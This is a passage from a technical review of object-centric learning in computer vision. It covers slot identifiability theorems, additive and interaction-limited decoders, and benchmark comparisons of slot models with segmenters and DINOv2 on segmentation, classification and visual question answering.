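The coffee cup comes from Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, which contains the first identifiability theorem for object slots. They describe an image as the output of a function f that takes K true slots with M numbers each. The function is smooth and invertible, so no two scenes produce the same image. They then make two assumptions about how it draws objects:

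- Compositionality: each pixel depends on at most one slot. If ∂fₙ/∂zₖ is not zero for pixel *n* and slot *k*, it must be zero for every other slot. Which slot a pixel depends on can change from scene to scene, since objects move.
- Irreducibility: nobody can split an object's pixels into two groups that share no information.

They define shared information by counting the independent ways in which a group of pixels can change when the slot changes, which is the rank of a matrix of derivatives. Two groups share information if the rank for both together is less than the sum of their separate ranks. Take a ball with a horizontal position, a vertical position and a colour. Its left half can change in three independent ways, and so can its right half. The whole ball can also change in only three ways, because the same position and colour determine both halves. If one slot drew a ball and a separate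 box, each with its own three numbers, the rank for both together would be six, the sum of their separate ranks, and they would count as two objects. This resembles Greff and colleagues' predictability criterion, but it doesn't depend on how often things appear together.

The theorem covers any network whose encoder is smooth and invertible and whose decoder lets each pixel depend on at most one slot. If real images satisfy the assumptions, each slot holds all the information about one object and none about the others. The slots may come in a different order, and the numbers inside them may have a different format. Objects can be correlated in any way, as long as every combination is possible.

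The proof is essentially a counting argument. Suppose the ball and the box need three numbers each, and the network has two slots of three numbers, just enough for the scene. If one slot drew the left half of the ball and the other drew the right half, both would have to store the ball's position and colour, leaving no numbers for the box. The network could then not redraw every scene. Any other split of the ball also wastes at least one number, because irreducibility guarantees that the parts share information. Compositionality rules out storing that information once and letting both slots affect the same pixels.

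To measure how far a decoder is from compositionality, Brady and colleagues define the compositional contrast:

C = Σₙ Σₖ﹤ⱼ ‖∂fₙ/∂zₖ‖ · ‖∂fₙ/∂zⱼ‖

For each pixel, the contrast multiplies the pixel's sensitivity to one slot by its sensitivity to another, and adds up the products for all pairs of slots. A pixel with sensitivities of 0.9 and 0 contributes nothing, while one with 0.5 and 0.4 contributes 0.2. The contrast is zero exactly when every pixel responds to at most one slot, so a network that reduces both its reconstruction error and its contrast to zero meets the theorem's conditions.

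Brady and colleagues first tested this on artificial data, in which a small random network turned each true slot into 20 numbers. They trained 180 models with two, three or five slots and different penalties on the contrast. The models that kept both quantities low recovered the true slots, and models with a high contrast did worse. The pattern was similar when the objects' properties were correlated.

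They then trained Slot Attention, MONet and a simpler network on images of two to four flat shapes. None of these networks penalises the contrast, but those with a lower contrast and a lower error generally separated the objects better. The theorem did not strictly apply, because each slot had 16 numbers for an object with five properties. The networks used some of the extra numbers to store information about other objects, which their decoders apparently ignored. This does not always lower scores such as FG-ARI, because the masks can be accurate even when the slots are not cleanly separated.

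Training a network to reduce the contrast directly is computationally demanding because it requires derivatives of derivatives. *Identifiable Object-Centric Representation Learning via Probabilistic Slot Attention* (Kori, Locatello and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a network with only 500,000 parameters would need at least 125 GB of graphics memory to process 32 images at a time.

Real scenes break compositionality wherever two objects affect the same pixel, as with reflections, glass and the edge where one object partly hides another. Interchangeable slots also break invertibility, because swapping the contents of two slots leaves the image unchanged. Brady and colleagues expect that the proof can be adapted to allow swaps. Current slot models violate the conditions too, since their slots are oversized and their training doesn't require a contrast of zero.

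### Images as sums

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, study decoders that draw one picture per slot and add them up:

f(z) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + … + f_K(z_K)

Any smooth decoder that satisfies compositionality has this form, but an additive decoder can also let two slots contribute to the same pixel.

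Additivity greatly reduces what a network has to learn. Suppose the ball and the box can each be in ten positions. There are 100 combinations, but only 20 single-object pictures. If x(i, j) is the image with the ball in position *i* and the box in position *j*, then

x(7, 8) = x(7, 1) + x(1, 8) − x(1, 1)

On the right side, everything cancels except the ball in position 7 and the box in position 8. The 19 images with at least one object in position 1 are therefore enough to work out the other 81.

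The training images must be suitably connected, though. Suppose the ball and the box are both in low positions (1 to 5) in half of the images and both in high positions (6 to 10) in the other half. Each object appears in all 10 positions, but a network could still add a faint pattern to every picture of a low ball and subtract it from every picture of a low box. The two changes would cancel out in the training images, but the pattern would appear when a low ball was combined with a high box.

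This arithmetic assumes that we know where the objects are. The theorem deals with a learner that has only unlabelled images, and with positions that vary continuously instead of on a grid. Besides smooth, invertible functions, it requires the following:

- True images are sums with one term per object, and the learned decoder has the same form. It redraws the training images perfectly from a code with as many numbers as the true one.
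- One can get from any training scene to any other by gradual changes that stay within the range of the training scenes. Otherwise the network could give the ball to slot 1 in one group of scenes and to slot 2 in another.
- Each object's picture must determine the values in its slot, and must change in a sufficiently nonlinear way. If every picture were a linear function of its slot, a decoder could undo a scrambled code like *a* and *b* and still be additive. Changes in brightness alone would be linear, while movement across the image is not.

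Under these conditions, each slot corresponds to one object, and the decoder correctly draws every new combination of single-object states, as long as each state occurred in training. Some of these combinations may be physically impossible, such as two solid balls in the same place.

Lachapelle and colleagues compared an additive decoder with an unrestricted one on images of two balls. In one experiment, the balls moved only up and down, and the training images never showed both in the upper half. The scores below show how well the balls' true positions can be predicted from the matching parts of the code, where 100 is a perfect score. Each score is an average over ten runs, and the first two rows use a different measure from the last two.

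| Images | Additive decoder | Unrestricted decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Balls move vertically, scenes like those in training | 91.5 | 70.6 |
| Balls move vertically, both in the upper half | 89.5 | 73.7 |
| Balls move in two dimensions, independent positions | 92.2 | 53.9 |
| Balls move in two dimensions, correlated positions | 99.9 | 78.1 |

Both decoders reconstructed the training images with very small errors, so reconstruction error alone would not have shown which one had separated the balls. The additive decoder did worse when the researchers split the training scenes into disconnected groups, as the theory predicts.

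These images contain no occlusion, which additive decoders can't draw. Where a red ball hides part of a blue box, an additive decoder would add the red and the blue together, as if the ball were transparent. Slot models avoid this with masks, but the masks make their decoders non-additive, because raising the ball's mask score lowers the box's share of the pixel. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the standard decoder. It also doesn't cover scenes with two indistinguishable objects or a varying number of objects.

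### The encoder has to generalise too

An additive decoder can draw a new combination of objects if it receives the right slots, but an agent looking at a new scene has to get those slots from the image with an encoder. The encoder is usually a flexible network that has learned to invert the decoder only on training images, so its training doesn't determine which slots it will produce for a new combination.

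Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, solve this by training the encoder on images that the decoder makes up. They encode two training images and build a new set of slots z′ by taking some slots from each. The decoder draws the new scene, and the encoder must recover the slots from the drawing. The compositional consistency loss is the average error:

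L = E ‖g(f(z′)) − z′‖²

Here f is the learned decoder and g is the encoder. Because the encoder may return the slots in a different order, the method pairs them by best match before computing the loss. Wiedemer and colleagues prove that if this loss and the reconstruction error are both zero, the whole network generalises to every combination of the object states seen in training. The proof requires the decoder to be additive and to satisfy compositionality on the training images, and it keeps Brady and colleagues' assumptions about how the true images are generated. The training scenes must also cover anything that lies between two of them.

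The experiments used images of two flat shapes that never overlapped, with properties such as position, size and colour restricted to a diagonal strip of the possible combinations. The table shows R² scores, where 1 is perfect, as Wiedemer and colleagues added their conditions to Slot Attention one at a time. On combinations like those in training, every version scored 0.99 on both measures.

| Version of Slot Attention | Recovering objects in new combinations | Redrawing new combinations |
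|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Additive decoder | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Additive decoder and consistency loss | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Additive decoder, consistency loss and fixed starting slots | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Making the decoder additive hardly helped by itself, because the encoder still failed on new combinations. The fixed starting slots helped with redrawing because random ones make it harder for the encoder to produce the same output each time. The standard version's score for recovering objects varied considerably between runs, so exactly how far it fell short is uncertain.

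Mixing slots at random works less well for complicated scenes such as photographs, where it might combine two backgrounds and no objects. Standard slot models don't use the consistency loss, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that their encoders will generalise. They may still do so, because the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) reports an advantage for object-centric encoders in its harder tests, but it tests new combinations of properties, not the new combinations of whole objects that these theorems concern.

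*Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (2025) generalises the argument. It compares methods that perceive by inverting a learned decoder with methods that don't. For both, generalising to new combinations is ill-posed unless one restricts how scenes can produce images. With suitable restrictions on the decoder, the inverting methods can improve substantially on unseen combinations without more data, either by searching for a code that fits the image or by replay, which resembles Wiedemer and colleagues' training on made-up scenes.

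### Objects that affect one another

A theory without reflections or shadows leaves out most photographs. Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, allow objects to interact as long as their interactions are simpler than those between parts of the same object. A car can move without changing the structure of the street, but its front half can't move alone and leave anything we would call a car. They define the complexity of an interaction by which derivatives of the image are zero:

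| Order | What two objects can do | Condition for numbers zᵢ and zⱼ from different slots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | They never affect the same pixel | (∂f/∂zᵢ)(∂f/∂zⱼ) = 0 at each pixel |
| 1 | Both can affect a pixel, but their effects simply add up | ∂²f/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ = 0 |
| 2 | One can change the strength of the other's effect, but only in a fixed proportion | Every third derivative involving both is zero |

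For example, suppose a pixel on a shiny box has brightness *r* + *s* + 0.5*rs*, where *r* is the brightness of a nearby ball and *s* is the shininess of the box. The second derivative with respect to *r* and *s* is 0.5, so the two effects are not additive. But every third derivative involving both is zero, so this is an interaction of order 2.

The interaction asymmetry assumption is that, for some order *n*, different objects interact at order *n* or lower, while any two parts of the same object interact at order *n* + 1. Brady and colleagues proved their theorems for *n* = 0, 1 and 2, and conjectured that the approach works for higher orders. Setting *n* = 0 gives the 2023 theorem about one object per pixel, and *n* = 1 gives Lachapelle and colleagues' result about additive decoders.

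The proof again shows that a network can't split an object between slots. If it did, parts with an interaction of order *n* + 1 would be in different slots, but the decoder allows interactions of at most order *n* between slots. A further technical assumption rules out recoding the parts so that their interaction disappears. The network generalises to new combinations because the interactions between objects are polynomials of limited degree. The values of such a polynomial over a small range determine it everywhere, much as two points determine a line.

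With order 2, the theorem covers some simple interactions, but still not occlusion or reflection in general. When a ball moves in front of a box, the pixels it covers switch abruptly from the box's colour to the ball's, which no quadratic formula can reproduce. A reflection that slides across the box as the ball moves also needs more complicated terms.

Brady and colleagues also built a network based on the theory. Its encoder and decoder are transformers that don't use Slot Attention, but its code still consists of slots. To limit interactions, they penalise a pixel for attending to several slots at once. The penalty multiplies the pixel's attention to the two slots in each pair, then adds up these products. With two slots, attention of 0.9 and 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.09, while an even split gives 0.25. This penalty is a substitute for the compositional contrast that takes less compute.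 A separate penalty discourages the network from using more numbers than necessary.

The next table shows two scores for images of flat shapes (Sprites) and for CLEVR6, where solids cast shadows and reflections. The grouping score is an adjusted Rand index like FG-ARI, but it assigns each pixel to the slot that affects it most. The separation score measures how much of a pixel's sensitivity is to that slot. Both are averages over three runs.

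| Network | Sprites: grouping | Sprites: separation | CLEVR6: grouping | CLEVR6: separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention, decoding slots separately | 89.2 | 91.4 | 97.0 | 95.3 |
| Slot Attention, transformer decoder | 90.1 | 73.6 | 95.4 | 63.1 |
| Transformer, no penalties | 80.5 | 57.0 | 92.7 | 54.8 |
| Transformer, interaction penalty only | 82.8 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 51.6 |
| Transformer, capacity penalty only | 92.6 | 92.8 | 96.6 | 80.3 |
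| Transformer, both penalties | 93.6 | 95.0 | 96.5 | 83.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from the capacity penalty. This fits the counting argument, in which splitting an object is impossible only because the code has no room for duplicates. On CLEVR6, the interaction penalty alone makes both scores worse. Slot Attention with separate decoding has the highest separation score there, but unlike the transformer with both penalties, it fails to draw the reflections.

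The results suggest that a general architecture can learn to separate objects without Slot Attention's competition between slots. The inductive bias it still needs can come from the training objective. But the penalties only approximate the theorem's conditions, and the experiment did not test new combinations of objects. Handling those would also require the decoder to keep interactions simple outside the training data, and the encoder to invert the decoder there.

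### Restricting the slots instead

A powerful decoder that mixes slots can draw occlusion, but it doesn't satisfy any of these restrictions. Kori and colleagues therefore make assumptions about how the slots are distributed. In their probabilistic Slot Attention, each slot has a mean, a spread σₖ² and a weight πₖ, so the slots for one image form a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. The share of patch *n* that goes to slot *k* is

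Aₙₖ = πₖ N(kₙ; qₖ, σₖ²) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(kₙ; qⱼ, σⱼ²)

where kₙ is the patch's key, qₖ is the slot's query and N is the height of the bell curve. After training, averaging the mixtures for all images gives one large mixture that describes the slots of the whole collection.

Kori and colleagues prove that slots with this structure are identifiable up to their order and an affine transformation, which can stretch, rotate and shift the code. Roughly, bending the code would distort the bell-shaped clusters, so the only transformations left are those that keep lines straight. The method needs about as much compute as standard Slot Attention and avoids the computationally demanding contrast. It can also drop slots whose weights fall close to zero. In tests on simple two-dimensional data and image benchmarks, separate training runs produced slot distributions that matched up to an affine transformation.

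Agreement between runs is limited evidence that a network has found the true objects, because a network that cut every image into the same stripes would also give consistent results. The guarantee covers the true objects only if real scenes fit the assumed mixture. Ordinary Slot Attention doesn't meet the conditions, because it doesn't fit such a mixture to its slots.

An affine transformation can also mix the properties inside a slot, such as colour and size. *LinSlot* (2026) gives conditions for separating them. It models a slot as a sum of one term per property, plus random noise. Each property follows its own mixture of bell curves, and each term is piecewise affine, meaning it is made of straight or flat pieces. The properties are then identifiable up to their order, scale and offset. But the proof assumes that the properties are independent, and in real scenes they often aren't. For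 example, shape and colour are related in bananas, which are usually yellow.

Complete occlusion is a more basic problem. If a box hides a ball entirely, moving the ball slightly doesn't change the image, so no function can recover its position from that image alone. This violates the invertibility that the theorems about decoders assume. *Identifiable Object Representations under Spatial Ambiguities* (Kori, Toni and Glocker, 2025) combines slots from several views of the same scene and proves an identifiability result that doesn't require viewpoint labels. Datasets of single photographs, such as COCO, don't provide these extra views.

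## Controlled comparisons in vision

Real photographs rarely meet the conditions of these theorems, so researchers must test experimentally how well slots capture objects and whether capturing objects improves a network's performance on other tasks. A model could outline every object in a scene and still store little useful information about them.

### Slots against segmenters

Slot models face strong competition from segmenters, which are networks trained to outline the things in an image. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) tested two segmenters, High-Quality Entity Segmentation (HQES) and Segment Anything (SAM), on MOVi-C and MOVi-E. Neither segmenter had been trained on these datasets, which consist of computer-generated scenes with scanned objects in front of detailed backgrounds. Each scene has 3 to 10 objects in MOVi-C and 11 to 23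 in MOVi-E.

| Model | Training images with labelled masks | MOVi-C: FG-ARI | MOVi-C: mBO | MOVi-E: FG-ARI | MOVi-E: mBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot model with diffusion decoder | none | 66.9 | 43.6 | 67.6 | 26.4 |
| DINOSAUR | none | 67.0 | 34.5 | 71.1 | 24.2 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | none | 73.3 | 44.2 | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES | 151,000 | 79.3 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM | 11 million | 79.7 | 73.5 | 84.7 | 69.7 |

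FT-DINOSAUR is a version of DINOSAUR that fine-tunes its pretrained encoder and computes the target features with a separate network. According to Rubinstein and colleagues, it was the only model in the table trained on images from the MOVi collections. HQES still had more than twice its mBO on MOVi-E.

The low resolution of DINOSAUR's masks probably explains part of the mBO gap. DINOSAUR predicts one feature vector per patch, so its masks start as a coarse grid, which fits small objects badly. But the gap in FG-ARI is 16 points, and coarse edges are unlikely to explain all of it. DINOSAUR's fixed number of slots also limits it in crowded scenes, whereas a segmenter can return more masks when it detects more objects.

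Both segmenters date from 2023. Rubinstein and colleagues cite SAM 2, a successor that also handles video, but don't evaluate it, so their comparison may understate what segmenters can now do. For anyone who only needs masks of everyday objects, a segmenter is the better choice.

### What the labels change

HQES and all three slot models trained on photographs from COCO, but the slot models had to learn to find objects without the object outlines that HQES received. This difference should matter little to an engineer, because the masks are equally useful however the network learned to make them.

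The segmenters' use of labels matters much more for a theory of learning. HQES shows that a network trained on labelled object outlines can outline objects it has never seen. It doesn't show how a learner could discover objects without such labels, which infants and newly hatched chicks don't get. The segmenters get their object bias from labels, while slot models get much of theirs from their structure. A higher score for the segmenters therefore doesn't show whether that structure is a good substitute for labels.

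Rubinstein and colleagues think the field should stop insisting on unsupervised learning. They say it became standard because researchers assumed they had no ground truth to learn from, and that segmenters have removed this obstacle. They make an exception for models of human perception, for which they recommend only the kinds of supervision available to a developing child. Infants get motion and depth as well as images, so by this standard a slot model trained on still photographs is not a realistic model of an infant either.

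In a simulated scene, researchers can check a slot against the object's true position and colour. The true variables behind a photograph are unknown, so slot researchers came to rely on masks, decoding each slot and checking whether it contains a single object.

Many slot researchers, including Liu and colleagues, define object-centric learning as unsupervised, so they can reply that the segmenters solve a different problem. They can also measure something other than masks. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* cites the call by Rubinstein's group to move beyond segmentation scores, and tests whether slots help a network answer questions. Unlike a mask, a slot contains a description of its object that other networks can use.

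### Misleading backgrounds

A segmenter can also supply descriptions when combined with an image encoder. Rubinstein and colleagues built OCCAM, a method that cuts out each masked region, places it on a grey background, enlarges it and passes it to an encoder. They used it to classify images in which the background suggests the wrong answer. Their main encoder was CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. It can classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog".

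OCCAM must also select the cut-out that shows the object to classify. One selector runs five versions of CLIP on every cut-out and picks the one for which their predictions are most certain. The other picks the cut-out for which CLIP assigns the highest probability to the correct label. Because this selector needs the correct label in advance, its scores estimate how accurate classification could be with good masks if another method chose the right cut-out.

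The table shows accuracy in per cent. Waterbirds puts land and sea birds on land or sea backgrounds. UrbanCars puts city and country cars on city or country backgrounds and adds an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. For these two datasets, the table gives accuracy on the worst-scoring group of images. ImageNet-9 puts objects from nine broad classes on backgrounds from other classes, and the ImageNet-D images show objects in odd places, such as plates in a swimming pool.

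| Image given to CLIP | Selector | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | ImageNet-9 | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | – | 83.6 | 87.2 | 91.9 | 17.6 |
| Cut-out by FT-DINOSAUR | CLIP's certainty | 83.8 | 95.2 | 84.0 | 52.4 |
| Cut-out by HQES | CLIP's certainty | 86.8 | 95.2 | 88.6 | 60.4 |
| Cut-out by FT-DINOSAUR | True label | 92.1 | 98.4 | 93.8 | 57.7 |
| Cut-out by HQES | True label | 96.0 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 68.0 |

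Without the true label, cut-outs help greatly on ImageNet-D, somewhat on UrbanCars, and only a little on Waterbirds. On ImageNet-9, CLIP does better with the whole image. The perfect score on UrbanCars depends on the true label.

Choosing by the true label can also inflate a score, because it gives CLIP several attempts at each image. UrbanCars has only two classes, so one cut-out that happens to suggest the right class may be enough for a correct answer. HQES may also get more attempts than FT-DINOSAUR, which always had five slots. The inflation seems small, at least on Waterbirds. Correct outlines of the birds gave 96.7%, close to the 96.0% for HQES, and the selector picked something other than the bird in only five of 100 sampled images.

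Choosing the object is therefore a large part of the remaining problem. In a separate test on ordinary ImageNet photographs, the two selectors distinguished foreground from background almost equally well, scoring 90.1 and 89.6, where chance is 50. Yet on Waterbirds with HQES masks they are nine points apart, so the ImageNet test is a poor predictor of how well a selector will handle misleading backgrounds.

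OCCAM reached 78.5% on ImageNet-D using HQES masks and SigLIP, a network similar to CLIP. LLaVA 1.5, an early language model that accepts images, scored 73.3%. The comparison favors OCCAM, which apparently used the true label to choose its cut-out, while LLaVA had to answer from the image.

Cut-outs can also help diagnose why a network fails. CounterAnimals is a set of photographs of animals in common surroundings, such as polar bears on snow, and in less common ones, such as polar bears on dirt. CLIP scores 15.0 points lower on the photographs with less common surroundings. When Rubinstein and colleagues removed the backgrounds using HQES, the gap was still 8.8 points with the certainty selector and 8.5 with the true label. More than half of the gap therefore seems to have a cause other than reliance on the background, and the photographs with less common surroundings may simply be harder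 to classify.

The benefit in these tests comes from discarding everything except one object, which is not enough for a scene with several relevant objects. Cropping and enlarging a cut-out removes the object's position and size, so a network that has to identify what is to the left of the ball would need to get that information from the mask.

### When one object or the whole scene changes

Separate slots should limit the damage when something in a scene is unfamiliar. Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, tested this on five collections of synthetic images, including CLEVR, stacked blocks and flat shapes. They trained Slot Attention, MONet and two other slot models ten times on each collection. For comparison, they also trained two kinds of variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses the whole image into one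 vector and reconstructs the image from it, bringing the total to 250 models. They then trained small networks to predict the objects' properties, such as shape and colour, from the models' frozen representations of 10,000 images.

At test time, the researchers changed one object's colour, gave it a texture taken from Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*, or added a triangle to scenes that had contained only other shapes. New colours and shapes rarely affected how well the models separated the objects, while the new texture sometimes caused a moderate drop. Predictions about the changed object often became much worse, but predictions about the other objects hardly changed, as one would expect if each object has its own representation.

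Retraining the small networks on changed scenes didn't restore the lost accuracy, so the slot for the unfamiliar object seems to be missing information the networks needed.

Changes to the whole scene had more varied effects. Covering part of the image with a grey square, or including more objects than the models had seen in training, reduced mask quality only slightly, but cropping and enlarging the image often reduced it a lot. Predictions of object properties got worse under all of these changes, and retraining helped only a little.

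These results suggest that slot models are fairly robust, but they are weaker evidence that slot models are more robust than other networks. The VAEs usually predicted properties less accurately to begin with, and were often barely better than a predictor that ignored the image, so they had little accuracy to lose. They even did relatively well on images with extra objects, though some slot models did much better. The objects' properties were also independent of one another, which is rarely true outside synthetic images.

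### Answering questions about a scene

In *Exploring the Effectiveness of Object-Centric Representations in Visual Question Answering*, Karimi Mamaghan, Papa and colleagues (2024) compared 15 image representations on questions such as "How many green things are the same material as the purple cube?", which require a network to find several objects and compare them. They froze most of the image networks after pretraining and trained a transformer to choose an answer given the image representation and the question. In total they trained 684 of these transformers, each with 2, 5 or 15 layers.

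The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Multi-dSprites contains flat coloured shapes, and CLEVRTex contains solids with complex textures. VQA-v2 and GQA use photographs. The answering network had 15 layers except on VQA-v2, where the results are for 2 layers because larger networks overfitted. STEVE is a slot model designed for video, and DINOSAURv2 is DINOSAUR with features from DINOv2.

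| Representation | Multi-dSprites | CLEVR | CLEVRTex | VQA-v2 | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE (one vector) | 76.8 | 54.5 | 51.9 | – | – |
| Slot Attention | 95.4 | 92.5 | 55.3 | – | – |
| STEVE | 97.9 | 96.5 | 86.8 | 53.8 | 41.6 |
| DINOv2 | 94.2 | 98.9 | 93.8 | 58.4 | 51.3 |
| DINOSAURv2 | 94.4 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 61.3 | 51.1 |

The comparison between DINOv2 and DINOSAURv2 is the most informative because both use the same pretrained features. DINOv2 gives the answering network 256 vectors, one per image patch, and DINOSAURv2 reduces them to between 6 and 11 slots. This reduction barely lowers performance on CLEVRTex and GQA, and it improves performance on a subset of VQA-v2 limited to questions whose answers are "yes", "no" or a number up to 14.

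On CLEVR, the network's accuracy was 4.6 points lower with slots than with DINOv2's patches, and colour was the main problem. The network answered questions about an object's colour correctly 63.0% of the time with slots and 99.7% with patches. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues attribute the poor result on CLEVR to DINOSAURv2's sensitivity to its training settings. But the slots were also worse at colour on Multi-dSprites (78.0% against 84.8%), so compressing DINOv2's features into slots may tend to lose colour information.

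The slots' clearest advantage is that they make information easier to use. With a two-layer answering network, DINOSAURv2 outperformed DINOv2 on Multi-dSprites, CLEVRTex and GQA. With five layers, DINOv2 performed almost as well. Its patches evidently contained the relevant information about the objects, but the answering network needed more layers to extract it.

A single vector for the whole scene did far worse. Even with a 20-layer answering network, eight times as many images and five times as many training steps, the VAE fell short of a two-layer network using Slot Attention or DINOv2. This is strong evidence against representing a scene as one vector, at least one learned by a standard VAE. It doesn't show that slots are necessary, since DINOv2's patches avoid the problem too. Using several vectors also isn't enough by itself. A set of small convolutional networks, one for each expected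 object, scored only 48.1% on CLEVR when trained together with the answering network.

Mask quality was also a poor predictor of question-answering accuracy. STEVE separated objects badly but answered well, while an improved version of Slot Attention had the second-best masks on CLEVRTex but answered only 67.6% of questions correctly. Dittadi and colleagues had found that models with a higher FG-ARI were better at predicting object properties, so the link seems to depend on the models and the task. A test of whether a network could extract object properties from the representation took little compute and predicted Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues' question-answering results well.

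This weakens the argument that segmenters should replace slots because they produce better masks. Neither this study nor the 2026 benchmark on new combinations includes descriptions made from a segmenter's cut-outs, so it is unclear whether these would give better answers than slots.

### New combinations of familiar properties

*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* tests whether slots help networks recognise new combinations of familiar properties, such as a blue cube after seeing red cubes and blue balls. In its version of CLEVRTex, an object has one of eight shapes, three sizes and eight materials, which makes 192 combinations. The researchers kept 20% of these for testing and trained on 80% (easy), 40% (medium) or 20% (hard) of the total. They did the same with the household objects of MOVi-C. Super-CLEVR, which contains vehicles, was too easy at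 these levels, so the researchers trained on 10%, 5% and 1% of its combinations. Each training set had 40,000 images with about 42 questions per image.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers about new combinations for answering networks of two and five layers. The network in the last column received a list of the objects' true properties instead of an image.

| Test | DINOv2, 2 layers | DINOSAURv2, 2 layers | DINOv2, 5 layers | DINOSAURv2, 5 layers | True properties, 5 layers |
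|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex, easy | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 | 99.2 |
| CLEVRTex, medium | 58.8 | 71.2 | 70.3 | 73.3 | 97.5 |
| CLEVRTex, hard | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 | 76.2 |
| Super-CLEVR, easy | 60.9 | 60.6 | 68.1 | 64.6 | 93.3 |
| Super-CLEVR, hard | 49.7 | 50.9 | 51.7 | 52.1 | 67.0 |
| MOVi-C, easy | 57.5 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 59.2 | 96.3 |
| MOVi-C, hard | 51.4 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 78.8 |

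With two layers, slots score higher than DINOv2 on almost every test, by as much as 12 points. With five layers, DINOv2 scores higher on the easy tests, and the two are practically tied on the hard ones. All the scores on the hard tests are low. A network given only the questions got between 41% and 48% right on those tests, so neither representation helped much with the most unfamiliar combinations.

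Slots give the answering network far fewer vectors to process, so a further comparison matched both size and computing cost. A learned attention layer reduced DINOv2's 256 vectors to seven, the number of slots. On the easy CLEVRTex test with five layers, this version scored 78.9%, compared with 82.5% for the slots and 52.7% for seven k-means cluster centres. The advantage of slots over other compressed representations therefore comes from how they group the features as well as from their small number. Raising the number of slots from 7 to 11 increased the score to 85.7%, about the same as DINOv2 with all its patches.

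On the easy Super-CLEVR test, DINOv2 needed 1.5 times as much computing to match the slots' best result. With three times as much, it was 3.5 points ahead on the easy test but still not ahead on the hard one. These figures count only the computing used to train the answering network. They leave out the slot model's earlier training on images from each synthetic world, which DINOv2 did not receive. Some of the slots' advantage may come from this extra exposure. Training the attention layer on the questions gives DINOv2 some opportunity to adapt, but not an equivalent one.

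Better slots alone can't guarantee compositional generalisation. Even when the network was given the true properties of every object, its accuracy on CLEVRTex fell from 99.2% to 76.2% when the training set contained fewer combinations. Wiedemer and colleagues showed that a slot encoder can fail on new combinations of objects, and here the network that reads the representation fails as well.

*Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (Montero, Bowers and Malhotra, 2024) compares Slot Attention with a Wasserstein autoencoder, which represents the whole image as one vector, on reconstructing single objects. In one test, the training images never showed a pill-shaped object in half of the possible colours. Slot Attention reconstructed the missing combinations with an error of 9.8, compared with 180.3 for the autoencoder. Images with an error below 20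 generally look correct.

Slot Attention had more trouble when the training images left out half of the rotations of a heart. It seemed to recognise the shape and the angle but drew the heart imperfectly. Montero and colleagues suspected that the small notch at the top was the cause, because a notch at a new angle is a new pattern of pixels. They therefore made twelve shapes, each from five square blocks, with only straight edges and right angles, and left out half of the rotations of four of them. A simplified model drew the missing rotations well, with an error of 2.2 compared with 10.6 for the autoencoder. It could also draw shapes it had never seen, though its error rose sharply when six of the twelve were missing from training.

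The simplified model had only one slot, which it used to separate the shape from the background, so its success can't come from keeping several objects apart. Its code was also less useful than its drawings suggest. A classifier trained to name the shape from the code was right 97.7% of the time on familiar combinations and 49.9% on new ones. Most of these experiments used a single training run, so small differences may not be reliable.

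### Whether slots save data

Rubinstein and colleagues complain of a "consistent lack of empirical evidence" that object-centric methods improve sample efficiency. The earlier question-answering study by Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues partly supports them. Increasing the number of Multi-dSprites images from 40,000 to 320,000 reduced errors by roughly 20% to 40% for most representations, with or without slots. If slots were much more sample-efficient than the alternatives, their advantage should have been clearly larger on the smaller set. Slot Attention's lead over DINOv2 was 2.3 points with 40,000 images and 1.2 points with 320,000.

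*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* provides more direct evidence in favour of slots, using training sets of 1,024 images or more. In the easy MOVi-C test, slots were better at every size with a two-layer answering network. With five layers, DINOv2 overtook them only on the full set of 40,000 images. But with the smallest training sets, both representations struggled to beat a network given only the questions, so a lead at those sizes has little practical value.

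The complaint is therefore too strong for question answering in synthetic worlds, but the savings are modest and apply only to the last stage of learning. DINOSAURv2's slots depend on DINOv2, which had already been trained on 142 million images. The variety of the training images mattered more than their number. Nearly all the models did at least as well with about 16,000 images from the easy condition, which has the most combinations, as with 40,000 from the medium one.

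## Probing networks that were not built around objects

DINOv2 has no slots, but networks that used its patch features answered questions about scenes roughly as well as networks that used slots, so its features must contain usable information about objects. To find out what such a network has learned, researchers freeze it and train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a fact about the image from the network's activations.

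DINOv2 is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and gives each patch its own vector, or embedding. With patches of 14 by 14 pixels, an image 518 pixels wide and high becomes 37 × 37, or 1,369, patches. The network adds a code for each patch's position and then updates the embeddings layer by layer. In each layer, the patches exchange information through ordinary attention, which uses queries, keys and values as Slot Attention does, except that every patch has all three. Patch *i* collects

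oᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

where vⱼ is the value of patch *j* and Aᵢⱼ is the attention that patch *i* gives to it, which depends on how well the query of *i* matches the key of *j*. Queries and keys therefore determine where the information comes from, and values determine what it is.

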